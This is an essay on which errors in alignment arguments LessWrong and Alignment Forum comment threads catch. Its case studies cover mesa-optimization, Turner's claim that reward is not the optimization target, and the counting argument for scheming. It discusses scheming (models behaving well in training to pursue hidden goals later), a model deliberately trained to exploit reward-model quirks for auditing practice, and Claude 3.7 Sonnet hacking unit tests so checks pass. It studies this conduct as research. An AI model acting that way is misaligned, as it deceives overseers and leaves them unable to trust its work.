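# Which Errors in Alignment Arguments Forum Comments Catch, and Which Surface Only in Later Experiments or Formal Work

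## How comment threads review alignment arguments, and what counts as catching an error

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, act in accordance with human values and intentions. Researchers publish some of this work in journals and at machine-learning conferences. They post much of the rest on two connected websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where anyone can read it and many people can reply the same day. The main check on these posts is comment review, in which readers examine a post publicly in its comment thread, with no appointed referees.

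This arrangement was deliberate. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) says that journals or conferences might once have served the field best, but that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which it also calls "peer review" in quotation marks, now offer a better way to develop good standards. Anyone deciding how far to trust an argument published there needs to know what kinds of mistake this system finds. A careful reader can notice in an evening that a word changes meaning partway through an argument, but finding out that people do not behave as the argument assumes takes longer. The documented cases only partly support the expectation, based on this difference, that comments catch ambiguous wording, misused probability and stretched analogies, while undefined shared terms and hidden empirical assumptions survive until someone does formal work or runs an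 experiment.

### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about rationality. A nonprofit funded by donations runs the site. In LessWrong's FAQ, the site's team attributes its many posts about AI partly to Yudkowsky having also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for researchers, and by 2021 the Forum held about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The two sites share a database and user accounts, and everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong.

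Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators review a newcomer's first post or comment and reject what they think does not suit the site. They also sort every new post. A post can go on the Frontpage, which visitors see by default, if it is relevant to the site's main interests, will not date quickly and tries to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog. LessWrong bars first-time writers from submitting text from language models. Since March 2026 it has also required established users to put such text in labelled blocks, and its software now rejects posts from both groups when an AI-text detector gives them too high a score. The team's reasoning is relevant to review because a commenter who asks why the author is so sure of a claim needs an answer from somebody who actually held the belief.

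The Alignment Forum is much harder to enter. In 2021 it had 50 to 100 members who could post and comment without review, and its team did not expect the group to grow quickly. Anyone else's submission appears on LessWrong at once. The Forum's team promises to decide within three days whether to accept it on the Forum as well, and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. Members can also promote any LessWrong post or comment to the Forum. In reply to the complaint *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021), the team compared members to curators rather than authors and said that most people with posts on the Forum were not members. These rules were still in place in 2026.

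The same post can therefore have different comment threads on LessWrong and the Forum. Raemon's *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024), an announcement by a member of the LessWrong team, has 25 comments on LessWrong and six on the Forum. The LessWrong copy is the better place to check whether someone has already objected to an argument.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum both rank posts and comments by karma, their vote score. An upvote on LessWrong means "I want to see more of this". Votes from users with more karma count for more, and any user can cast a heavier "strong" vote. The Forum counts its own members' votes separately, and LessWrong displays that second score beside an omega sign. LessWrong comments also have agree and disagree buttons, so a reader can upvote a worthwhile objection while disagreeing with it. Each week the moderators curate about three posts, which puts a star beside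 each title and sends the post to a mailing list of more than 30,000 people as of January 2025.

None of these steps requires anyone to check whether the argument is right. Moderators judge whether a post fits the site, voters say what they would like more of, and curators look for posts that are well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. Some of these people will notice a mistake and vote accordingly, but others may not read the details closely. An interesting but flawed argument can therefore get karma, a star and a place on the Forum.

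Posts also get their attention early, because the front page sorts them by a mixture of karma and age. Users discussing this beneath LessWrong's guide for newcomers agree that comments on old posts are welcome, but one adds that few people are likely to see, vote on or answer them. An objection that takes ten minutes to write is therefore more likely to be read than one that takes three months of work, whichever is more important. Authors can also delete comments on their own posts and ban people from commenting there, if they have 2,000 karma for Frontpage posts or 50 for personal blogposts. A public moderation log lists deletions and bans, as a user pointed out beneath the FAQ, but someone who reads only the thread may never think to check it.

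### The yearly Review

The only organised re-examination of posts is LessWrong's Annual Review, which takes place long after the comment threads have gone quiet. Every winter since 2019, users have reviewed posts from an earlier year, which are one to two years old by then. LessWrong's wiki page calls the review "kind of like our site's peer review process" and explains that the delay lets early excitement fade and gives flaws time to surface.

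The Review has three phases. Users first spend two weeks nominating posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post with two positive votes goes forward. They then have four weeks to write reviews, which are special comments evaluating a post, and a post that nobody reviews drops out. In the last two weeks they vote on the remaining posts. Voting is quadratic, so each extra degree of support uses more points than the last. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength 1 takes one point, strength 4 takes 10 and strength 9 takes 45.

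RobertM, the team member who announced the Review of 2024's posts in *Are we full of bullshit?* (December 2025), wanted the Review to do more than pick winners. He wrote that when a widely spread idea turned out to be wrong, the community should ask whether anyone could have caught the mistake at the time, using a habit of reasoning that would not also have rejected the true ideas. He added that spreading the correction afterwards "can be pretty hopeless".

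The Review covers only a small part of the site. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (February 2026) reports that people wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, on all subjects. Users nominated 671 of them, and 196, about 4% of the year's posts, ended with at least one review and a positive vote total. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. A few more posts may have had reviews and a negative total, but for the great majority, the original comment thread is the only review they will ever get on the site.

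It is also uncertain whether the Review is good at finding errors in the posts it reaches. One commenter on the December announcement objected that it does not try to falsify anything, and proposed an opposite contest for posts that readers once loved and that proved false or hopelessly confused. Another participant replied that comparing the karma rankings with the Review's results would produce such a list. A third comment described a perverse incentive. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps a post he thinks undeserving. The organisers' remedy is to display criticism. If a critical review earns ten karma or more, the site shows a one-line version of it wherever it features the post. In *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* (January 2026), they asked for more thorough criticism of the leading posts because those posts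 were getting less scrutiny than they should. They wrote that the Review would ideally lead authors to fix notable errors, but "people disagree about what counts as an error". Some authors do revise their work. LessWrong's list of Review posts includes a December 2020 rewrite by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) of his 2019 post on why seeking power is useful for many goals.

### Raised, accepted, settled

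People disagree about what counts as an error, so it helps to distinguish three events. An error is raised when someone points it out in writing, whether or not anyone agrees. It is accepted when the author acknowledges or corrects it, and settled when a proof, computation or experiment shows that it exists or how large it is. Each event has its own lag, which is the time between the claim's publication and that event.

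Suppose an author publishes an argument in January 2020, a commenter objects two days later, and the author replies, unconvinced. In 2023 an experiment shows that the commenter was right, and in 2024 the author adds a correction at the top of the post. Catching the error took two days if the objection counts, three years if the experiment does, and four years if the correction does. All three answers are defensible, and they lead to very different opinions of comment threads. Errors can also skip a stage, as when an experiment settles one that nobody had raised or an author never replies.

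Objections take little effort to raise, and some are mistaken. It seems fair to credit a thread with catching an error only when a comment raised it and either the author accepted the point or someone later settled it in the commenter's favour. Other objections stay open. Acceptance is the weaker confirmation, since an author may concede an error in a claim that was sound. It can also be hard to date, because authors can edit posts after publication.

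RobertM remarked that most inquiry on LessWrong does not lend itself to experiments with decisive results, and that even where people can run replicable machine-learning experiments, nobody is sure how much the results bear on the questions behind the research. An experiment on one model may show that an argument fails for that model without settling whether the general claim is true.

Even after an error is accepted and settled, the mistaken claim may persist elsewhere, because people who read it in someone else's post or heard it in a talk aren't notified when the author corrects the original.

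### Six types of error

The six types below differ mainly in what a person would have to do to find the error. The examples are invented.

- *Conceptual ambiguity*: a word in an argument has two meanings, and the argument needs one in one step and the other in another. A post argues that a model "knows" the right answer, because a researcher can read it off the model's internal activations, and concludes that the model is lying when it answers wrongly, because it knows better.
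- *Misused probability*: the author assigns or combines probabilities in a way that the premises do not support. A post gives each of five safeguards a one-in-ten chance of failing and puts the chance that all five fail at one in 100,000, although a single software bug could disable them all.
- *Stretched analogy*: the author carries a conclusion over from a familiar case to a new one that differs in the very respect on which the conclusion depends. A post reasons that a laboratory can train a model out of deceit much as an owner trains a dog not to steal food, although the dog has not read the owner's plans.
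- *Unstated definition*: a whole community uses a term as if its meaning were fixed, though nobody has written it down. A dozen posts debate whether some training method makes models "more agentic", and none of them says how one would tell which of two models is the more agentic.
- *Hidden empirical assumption*: the argument needs a claim about how people or models behave, and the author neither states nor tests it. A proposal has a human supervisor approve every action of an AI agent, which protects anyone only if supervisors are still reading the requests after the first few hundred.
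- *Error in a proof*: a step in a mathematical derivation does not follow, or the theorem is false as stated. A post proves that a certain agent will never disable its off switch, and the proof divides by a quantity that equals zero whenever the agent has a reason to disable it.

The categories overlap somewhat. The safeguards example is an error of probability because a reader can see from the text alone that the author multiplied five numbers without arguing that the failures are independent. It could also be called a hidden empirical assumption, since whether the safeguards fail together is a fact about them, and checking it requires access to the systems. Conceptual ambiguity and unstated definition also look alike at first. A reader can expose an ambiguity within a single post by fixing one meaning for the suspect word and seeing which step fails. But an undefined shared term may cause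 no visible trouble in any single post, and a reader who learned it from the same community will have trouble noticing that it has no definition.

### What to record about each case

Comparing cases requires the same facts about every one. The table fills in a record for the invented safeguards post.

| Fact to record | Invented case |
|---|---|
| The claim and its date | 3 March 2021: all five safeguards fail together with a chance of 1 in 100,000 |
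| When someone raised the error | 5 March 2021, in a comment |
| Who raised it | A reader with no connection to the author |
| What that person did | Read the post, then recomputed the figure: if a shared bug has a chance of 1 in 100, so does total failure, at the least |
| Whether the author accepted it | Yes, in a correction on 20 March 2021 |
| What later work had relied on it | Two posts that quote the 1 in 100,000, one of them written after the correction |

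The critic's identity matters because the case for open threads rests on strangers contributing knowledge that the author lacks. If specialists who publish their own papers find nearly all errors of a certain type, the thread deserves little credit for catching them. The method entry records whether the critic read the argument, recomputed part of it (by reworking a proof or redoing a sum), or ran something, such as an experiment or code. Reading takes the least effort and running usually takes the most, so the method partly explains the lag. The last entry records the damage, since an error that stood for three years while nobody built on it did less harm than one that stood for three months at the base of a research programme.

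Records of this kind are biased because they include only errors that somebody found after publication. They omit mistakes that colleagues caught in private drafts, so they understate how much private review catches. They also omit mistakes that nobody has found yet, however old, so average lags calculated from the known cases are likely to be too short.

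## Checking for words that change meaning within an argument

A conceptual ambiguity should be the easiest of the six errors for a comment thread to catch, because a reader needs only the text to find one. The reader can write the argument out in steps, choose one definition for the suspect word, substitute it wherever the word occurs, and check whether each step is still true, then repeat this with each other plausible definition. If no single definition makes every step true, the argument seems to work only because the word changes meaning between steps.

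The invented post about the lying model has three steps when written out:

1. A researcher can read the right answer off the model's activations, so the model knows the right answer.
2. Anyone who knows the right answer and gives a wrong one is lying.
3. The model gave a wrong answer, so it was lying.

If "knows" means that the information is somewhere inside the model, step 1 is true but step 2 is false, since a student can have the right answer in her notebook and still give a wrong one in good faith. If "knows" means having a belief and drawing on it when speaking, step 2 is close to true, but step 1 is unsupported, because the researcher found the information without showing that the model uses it to answer.

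The conclusion could still be correct. The test shows only that these steps do not establish it, and that the author still needs evidence that the model uses the information. The test can also miss an error if the reader doesn't know a technical term's second meaning and so doesn't think to try it, which is roughly what went wrong with a popular post in 2020.

### The "emergence" of learning algorithms

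That year Adam Scholl posted notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at the AI company DeepMind, and on a 2018 paper by Botvinick's group. The group had used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that actions followed by reward become more likely.

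Many of the tasks were bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs it does not know. Each training episode was a new problem, so the network could not memorise the best option. After training, the researchers froze the weights, but the network still improved within each new problem, first trying the options and then settling on the most rewarding one. With the weights frozen, this improvement had to come from changes in the network's internal state. In one simulation the payoffs switched between stable and volatile periods, and the frozen network adjusted faster in the volatile ones, as people do. In another, based on an experiment that rewarded monkeys with juice for looking at the right picture, the researchers found units in the network that seemed to encode the expected value of the options.

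Botvinick described a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air". His group concluded that this would happen whenever reinforcement learning trained the weights of a system with memory on a series of similar tasks. Scholl called the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization, in which a trained system comes to contain an optimizer with its own objective. He took it as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce such optimizers. He found this alarming because an inner optimizer might pursue something its designers never intended.

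Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that cannot see which arm is best has to work it out from past observations, so the best policy (rule for choosing actions) must depend on them. When reinforcement learning works, it finds something close to the best policy. On this view, anyone who had asked what the best policy looked like would have predicted the result.

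A made-up two-armed bandit shows what Shah meant. Suppose one arm pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and A and B are equally likely to be the good arm. Each win on A or loss on B multiplies the odds that A is the good arm by nine, and each loss on A or win on B divides them by nine. The best policy is to keep a score, adding one for each result that favours A and subtracting one for each that favours B, and to pull A when the score is above zero and B when it is below. This rule never changes, but an observer would see an agent that starts by guessing and soon plays the right arm almost every time.

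The running score is a learning algorithm in one sense, but it is not what most people mean by an optimizer. The table shows the argument in Scholl's post with each sense substituted in.

| Step | "Learning algorithm" means a rule that uses past observations to choose better actions | "Learning algorithm" means a search that generates possible plans and rates them against an objective |
|---|---|---|
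| 1. The frozen network kept improving, so it contains a learning algorithm | True, and basic theory predicts it | Does not follow, since the running score also improves and generates no plans |
| 2. A network that contains a learning algorithm is a mesa-optimizer | False, unless the running score counts as a mesa-optimizer too | True, if the objective is the network's own |
| 3. So the experiment is evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimizers | Adds almost nothing to what theory already implied | Fails with step 1 |

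Shah accepted "learning algorithm" as a description of the network but objected to readers changing their minds about mesa-optimization because of it. Most people he had talked to thought mesa-optimization depends on which algorithm the weights encode, and good behaviour in the training environment cannot reveal the algorithm, because a network may have memorised what good behaviour looks like.

Shah credited another reader, Nevan, with making part of this point first. One comment in the thread illustrated it with a crude rule that might solve the task: nine times out of ten, choose the picture that has earned the most reward lately, and otherwise choose at random. A reply defended the researchers, saying they usually claim that such networks do more than this and keep track of everything an ideal Bayesian learner would need. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a later paper co-written by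 Botvinick, supports this view by citing results showing that this kind of training can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which make the best possible use of the evidence. But the running score is also Bayes-optimal and involves no search through plans, so evidence that the network learned extremely well doesn't settle whether it searched.

Scholl, who said he did not work in machine learning, restated Shah's position as a list of claims and asked whether he had it right. He then pointed out that the DeepMind researchers had been surprised by their result, although nearly all of them had published machine-learning papers before, and that an OpenAI team had described a similar result in similar terms. Shah agreed that the researchers' surprise counted against his belief that specialists would find the result obvious.

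The word "search" proved as ambiguous as "learning algorithm". Scholl cited an experiment designed to test whether a trained network had only learned which actions are rewarded or planned ahead using an internal model of its environment. The experimenters thought the evidence favoured planning, which sounded like search to Scholl. He joked that he was becoming a "search panpsychist", because so many things look like search from the right angle. Shah replied that under such a broad definition, any generally intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning is automatically a mesa-optimizer. The probability of mesa-optimization in such systems is then about 1, so no experiment can raise it.

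Another participant, Vaniver, suggested a meaning more directly relevant to safety, which is whether a system in use acquires new abilities or only recognises tasks from its training. A safety guarantee that relies on the system lacking some ability would still hold if the system only recognised tasks, but might fail if it learned new ones. Shah accepted this as a possible meaning but said the paper still provided roughly zero evidence for it.

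#### How the error got past so many readers

The post had 58 Alignment Forum karma when Shah commented, which he said made it the highest-voted post in the Forum's history. Moderators had curated it, and it had already influenced a post by Abram Demski. Demski distinguished inner systems that search from those that only control, and used the bandit network as a reason to worry about both. One participant thought the record meant little, because votes had gained weight over the years and the gap between this post and four others with more than 50 karma was noise. Shah agreed about the noise but still lowered his opinion of what the Forum considers important.

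Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced the term mesa-optimization, then explained that he had seen the problem too. He had described it to another researcher in conversation before Shah commented, but he had still upvoted the post, and he hadn't commented because he felt he would only be repeating himself. When someone remarked that Hubinger's case made it hard to conclude much from the votes, Shah put the chance that most upvoters had missed the problem at 98%. Nobody polled the upvoters, so the 98% is only a measure of Shah's confidence. The moderator who had curated the post said that he had relied mainly on two colleagues' judgement, partly because he had seen little disagreement. He withdrew his endorsement, although he had not checked Shah's comment either.

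Scholl added a note beside his claim about mesa-optimization, saying that some commenters, such as Shah and Hubinger, disagreed. They had raised the error, but he did not accept it. Still, the running score is enough to show that improvement with frozen weights does not imply search, and a reader could have worked that out on paper the day the post appeared. To find out whether this particular network searched, someone would have to work out what its weights compute, or put it in situations where a planner and a set of habits would behave differently. The planning experiment that Scholl cited was an attempt at this, and it was more relevant to mesa-optimization than the bandit result in his headline.

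### Whose optimization target?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gave readers a better start by defining its key term at the top. A "reward optimizer" is an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Turner strongly disagreed with the view, which he attributed to many people and a standard textbook, that capable agents trained by reinforcement learning would turn out this way.

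Part of Turner's case was a substitution test. The word "reward" suggests something the agent enjoys, so he replaced it with "cognition-updater", because reward in training changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. Suppose a trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led it to find the trash and put it away. Turner saw no reason why the robot would want to press the button after learning what it does, since pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again. Without the suggestive word, the claim that a trained agent wants its reward needs an argument.

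The usual argument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He acknowledged that some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy, but said their conditions do not hold in practice. For example, an agent that tried every action would quickly destroy itself.

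The title had an ambiguity of its own, since it did not say whose optimization target reward is not. REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner had in mind, shows why this matters. After the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*, the training algorithm changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable, and α is a small constant. The reward controls how far the weights move. The network never has to receive *R* as an input or represent it internally. Yet the average of this change, over the actions that the network might take, points in the direction that most increases expected reward, so the training algorithm is climbing towards higher reward. Reward is therefore the training algorithm's target, and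 it need not be the trained network's.

One commenter disliked the title for this reason. He proposed always saying whether one means the algorithm or the policy, and predicted that most reinforcement-learning researchers would then give sensible answers. Another reader restated the claim more narrowly, as saying that current training methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. He found this version more obviously true and less interesting than the original. Ambiguous titles tend to make the interesting version of a claim seem credible because the obvious version is true.

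The clarification did not resolve all of the disagreement. Turner described confronting Yoshua Bengio after a talk, and a commenter wondered whether Bengio had meant the training process while Turner meant the trained policy. Turner replied that Bengio had clearly meant trained policies and how they would act outside their training conditions, although Bengio later seemed to soften the claim.

Olli Järviniemi distinguished another pair of readings. In a favourable review, he wrote that some people believe reward is the target by definition, and that Turner was right to correct them. He later withdrew the review, then reinstated it with a warning that a casual reader might have taken him to mean that reward-seeking is unlikely. He thought various forms of it were very likely, and that this was compatible with Turner's point. He also complained that "maximizing reward" could refer to several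 different quantities.

The scope of the claim changed as well. In November 2022 Turner corrected a statement about how rewards strengthen the thoughts that precede them, saying it was not true in general. In September 2023, about fourteen months after publication, he added that the post concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without planning in a model of the world. The body of the post still included his view that the key lessons probably applied more generally. In a retrospective he called it his most important post of 2022 and regretted the in-group terminology. On his own website, he replaced his conclusion that reward is "not an optimization target at all" with the milder claim that it does not automatically describe the trained AI's values.

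| Reading of "reward is not the optimization target" | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The training algorithm does not push towards higher reward | False for policy-gradient methods | A short derivation |
| It is not true by definition that a trained agent pursues reward | True | Reading the definitions |
| No trained agent pursues reward | False if a single example exists, and Turner never claimed it | One clear example |
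| Agents trained by present methods do not usually end up pursuing reward above all else | Open | Experiments in which reward and the task come apart |

### What the later experiments tested

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published work on auditing language models for hidden objectives, and some readers thought it refuted Turner. The researchers gave a model documents about quirks supposedly favoured by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those quirks, and it went on to exploit others it had only read about. One commenter concluded that reward had become the model's optimization target although nobody had instructed it to maximize reward.

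This model is good evidence against the claim that no trained agent pursues reward, but Turner had written that reward *can* be an agent's target. The researchers deliberately gave the model this trait so that auditors could practise uncovering it. They did not design the experiment to measure how often ordinary training produces the trait. A model trained on information about what its scorer likes, and trained to supply it, starts much closer to reward-seeking than Turner's trash robot.

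Another objection in the same discussion did not depend on the experiment. A commenter argued that Turner's claims cover an irrelevant class of algorithms, because language models learn from text written by people, who do plan with a model of the world, and a sufficiently smart and knowledgeable planner will optimize its reward. Another participant replied that he was a human and would not leave his family for an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences, though he allowed that people optimize reward in some sense. The exchange raises the same difficulty with the word "target", because a person can learn from pleasure all his life without choosing it over everything else.

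Five years after Shah's comment, people were still using "mesa-optimizer" for quite different things. When asked whether the audited model qualified, one participant said that every large language model since GPT-3 had been a mesa-optimizer, and another said that this one was, in a weak sense.

Järviniemi's example of reward-seeking came from ordinary use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes "hacked" unit tests by getting the automatic checks on its code to pass without solving the problem. He was unsure how strategic such behaviour would become. The example resembles Turner's case of reward without task completion, but it is weak evidence for the same reason as the red object. Passing tests coincided with reward in training, so a model that pursues reward and a model with a strong habit of getting tests to pass would both hack the tests. The title of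 a December 2025 post makes the same objection, stating that "reward hacking" by models of that year does not show that reward is the optimization target.

Researchers have since begun to study how reward-seeking emerges in toy settings, where they control what the agent experiences. These experiments can show when an agent in such a setting begins to pursue reward, but they can't by themselves show how often commercial models do, because those models' training starts from human text and mixes many tasks. Turner's definition suggests a more direct experiment, in which an ordinarily trained model chooses between completing its task without reward and collecting the reward without completing the task. The test would work only if the model understood which option led to the reward and the experimenters had not taught it to prefer either.

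## Checking arguments that rest on probability

A reader can also check many arguments about probability on paper, by asking what the author counted and why each item should have equal weight. In February 2024 two critics checked one of the main arguments that AI systems might deceive their makers in this way, and commenters then applied the same check to the critics' argument. Within a week the participants largely agreed on one thing that should not be counted, but people were still arguing about the conclusion in May 2026.

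### The counting argument for scheming

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training as a strategy, so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, who researches AI risk, examined the reasons for expecting this in a report called *Scheming AIs*, and thought that some version of the counting argument lay beneath most of them. It has four steps:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward.
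2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the current training episode, because it treats good behaviour as a means to that goal.
3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect training to select a schemer.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, does the selecting in step 4. It changes a network's weights in many small steps that reduce its errors. Carlsmith saw that SGD might favour one kind of model even if the other kind were more numerous, so he relied more on a looser version of the argument. In this "hazy" counting argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some account of why training would avoid them. He admitted that this was not especially principled.

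Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked both versions. They traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. Elsewhere its answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes, as in a puzzle they cite from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nothing else is known about them. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under 50 centimetres. Those are the cubes with volumes under an eighth of a cubic metre, so if every volume is equally likely, they make up only an eighth of the output.

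They also constructed a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right and fails on new ones. To generalize, a network must compute a fairly specific function, but an overfitting network can do almost anything on inputs it has not seen. By this argument, there are "more" overfitting networks, so we should expect SGD to select one.

One example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 answers to each remaining problem, so the share of these functions that also get most of the others right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Larger networks can express more bad functions, but they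 usually generalize better than smaller ones.

Belrose and Pope used an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that real networks can represent the bad functions. The experiment rewarded networks during training for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored under 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training from the same region of weights produced a network that scored 98.5%, so SGD avoids the bad networks even though they are often close by.

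A defender of the counting argument could still restrict the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer applies it only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI had a "goal slot", a separate component whose contents explained its behaviour, the defender could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope thought training was unlikely to produce such a component, because a planner general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of resources, and they regarded an AI's "goal" as mostly a summary of its behaviour. Carlsmith objected that people's goals explain what they do, as when someone books a flight to New York because she wants to be there.

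### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger commented on the Alignment Forum copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the post did not rebut the kind of counting argument he favoured, though he allowed that some people might make the simpler one. In an edit to the comment, he added an exercise about data points arranged in a line and a learner that prefers functions a random computer program is more likely to compute. The argument in the exercise is that the learner will memorize the points, because there is only one way to implement a line but there are many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

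The mistake is assuming that only one program implements a line. Many programs do, and anyone can make more by adding comments or other useless bits to the shortest one. The count has to include them all.

In a made-up example, every program is 100 bits long and the computer ignores any bits after the end of the instructions. If the line needs 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ programs compute it. If a memorizing function needs 30 bits, only 70 are free, so 2⁷⁰ programs compute it.

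| | The line | 2¹⁵ memorizing functions | 2²⁵ memorizing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for each function | 10 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Number of functions | 1 | 32,768 | 33,554,432 |
| 100-bit programs, all functions together | 2⁹⁰ | 2⁸⁵ | 2⁹⁵ |
| Share of all 100-bit programs | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻⁵ |
| Odds against the line | | The line wins 32 to 1 | Memorizing wins 32 to 1 |

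The shares are approximate because they leave out longer programs that compute the same function. In the middle column, counting functions gives odds of 32,768 to 1 for memorizing, while counting programs gives odds of 32 to 1 for the line. Counting programs does not always favour the simpler function, though. Each extra bit halves a function's share, so functions that are 20 bits longer than a simpler one have a larger combined share once there are more than 2²⁰ (about a million) of them.

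The same reasoning explains why the addition network is consistent with an argument that counts programs. Some random programs start with an instruction to look up answers in a table. Random bits fill the table, so the chance that all 992 training answers are right is one in 19,999⁹⁹², or about 2⁻¹⁴¹⁷⁴. A program that adds gets them all right automatically. Programs that add therefore make up a far larger share of the random programs that fit the training data, as long as their instructions are not some 14,000 bits longer than the lookup instruction, and addition takes far fewer bits than that. The table's other 100 million entries can be anything, and they don't change the total share of lookup programs that fit the data, because each additional bit of table halves each function's share and doubles the number of functions.

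Memorizers are less probable here because they match the training data only by luck. But a schemer, by assumption, gets high reward because it works out what its trainers want, so every training example it handles well is as consistent with scheming as with honesty. The failure of the overfitting argument is therefore less reassuring about scheming than the identical wording of the two arguments suggests. Carlsmith touched on this when he asked in what sense a schemer behaves differently during and after training, since it pursues the same goal in both.

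For scheming, Hubinger's kind of count depends on how much longer the instructions for a deceptive objective are than those for an aligned one, and on how many deceptive objectives there are at each length. He usually argues that the simplest deceptive objective has shorter instructions than an aligned one, but in the thread he assumed the opposite to isolate the effect of counting. The argument then works only if there are enough deceptive objectives to make up for their extra length, as in the table's last column. The table doesn't show whether there are enough.

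### "Only one saint"

Alex Turner, whose objection to treating reward as an agent's target appeared earlier, told Hubinger that a draft of the post had already made Hubinger's point. The draft's explanation was that both counting arguments failed because they counted functions rather than parameterizations, the particular settings of a network's weights. Many settings produce the same function. Hubinger said he would be much happier with that version, though he would still object that the counting arguments he liked had always been about parameterizations.

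Turner did not see how that could be true, because Hubinger had said in a talk that there was "only one saint". Hubinger had divided well-behaved models into Christs, who simply have the right values, Martin Luthers, who follow an external description of them, and Pascals, who care about something else and behave well for fear of punishment. He had counted essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. Counting settings of the weights would give far more than one Christ. In a layer of 100 hidden units, for instance, swapping any two units along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so a single function has at least 100! (about 10¹⁵⁸) settings.

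Hubinger answered that he had been giving a very high-level explanation in a talk. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who had argued several times that Hubinger never meant to count functions, agreed that the claim about one Christ was wrong for real networks. Another participant found that someone in the talk's audience had asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or weights. Hubinger had replied that he could mean either, and that the two came "pretty close" to matching one to one.

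That answer conflicts with his exercise, which works only if functions differ enormously in how many implementations they have. The talk had used "model" in two senses, so the error was partly a conceptual ambiguity of the kind described in the previous section. It remained until somebody tried a calculation, because "there are more Pascals than Christs" sounds equally plausible in either sense.

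Hubinger also objected, mistakenly, that the post's reasoning did not correspond to any well-defined mathematical object. Belrose asked whether the set of functions over a finite range of numbers was not well defined, and Turner pointed out that the post had described a precise procedure, sampling uniformly from the representable functions that do well on the training set. They were right about the addition problem, because the list of possible functions is very long but finite, and one can give every function on a finite list the same probability. Hubinger offered to apologize if he had misread anyone but maintained that counts over functions are not well defined in general. Greenblatt considered the post's version a valid formalization, though a bad one.

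### From random programs to trained networks

Belrose's more serious complaint was that Hubinger's reasoning concerned the wrong kind of learner. The universal prior weights functions by the random programs that compute them, and Solomonoff induction is the idealized prediction method built on it. No physical computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and Belrose thought deep learning did not resemble it in any meaningful way. She granted that such a learner might produce schemers, and took this as a reason not to use it as a model of neural networks.

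The two also disagreed about whether the universal prior was indifferent. Belrose said that nobody can give every infinite string of bits the same probability, and that favouring short programs is a substantive assumption. Hubinger replied that the indifference is between 0 and 1 at each new bit, and that the preference for short programs follows from it. Hubinger was right about the mathematics. Tossing a fair coin for every bit gives each infinite string a probability of zero and each 10-bit prefix a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, which is a valid uniform distribution. But this doesn't show that gradient descent resembles coin-tossing. The disagreement also illustrates Belrose and Pope's original complaint, since indifference over bits and indifference over functions lead to opposite predictions about the same learner.

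Hubinger said his objection did not depend on Solomonoff induction, which he had used only to expose the flaw. He compared a formalism to a proof-checker, which catches bad steps but does not guarantee that the assumptions are true. He thought most ways of making the mathematics more like a real network would not change the conclusion, and he invited Belrose to present a model that gave a different result. Turner called this a strange burden of proof, because someone can show that a model is wrong without having a better one. He also thought that expressing a set of intuitions in symbols made them harder to criticize.

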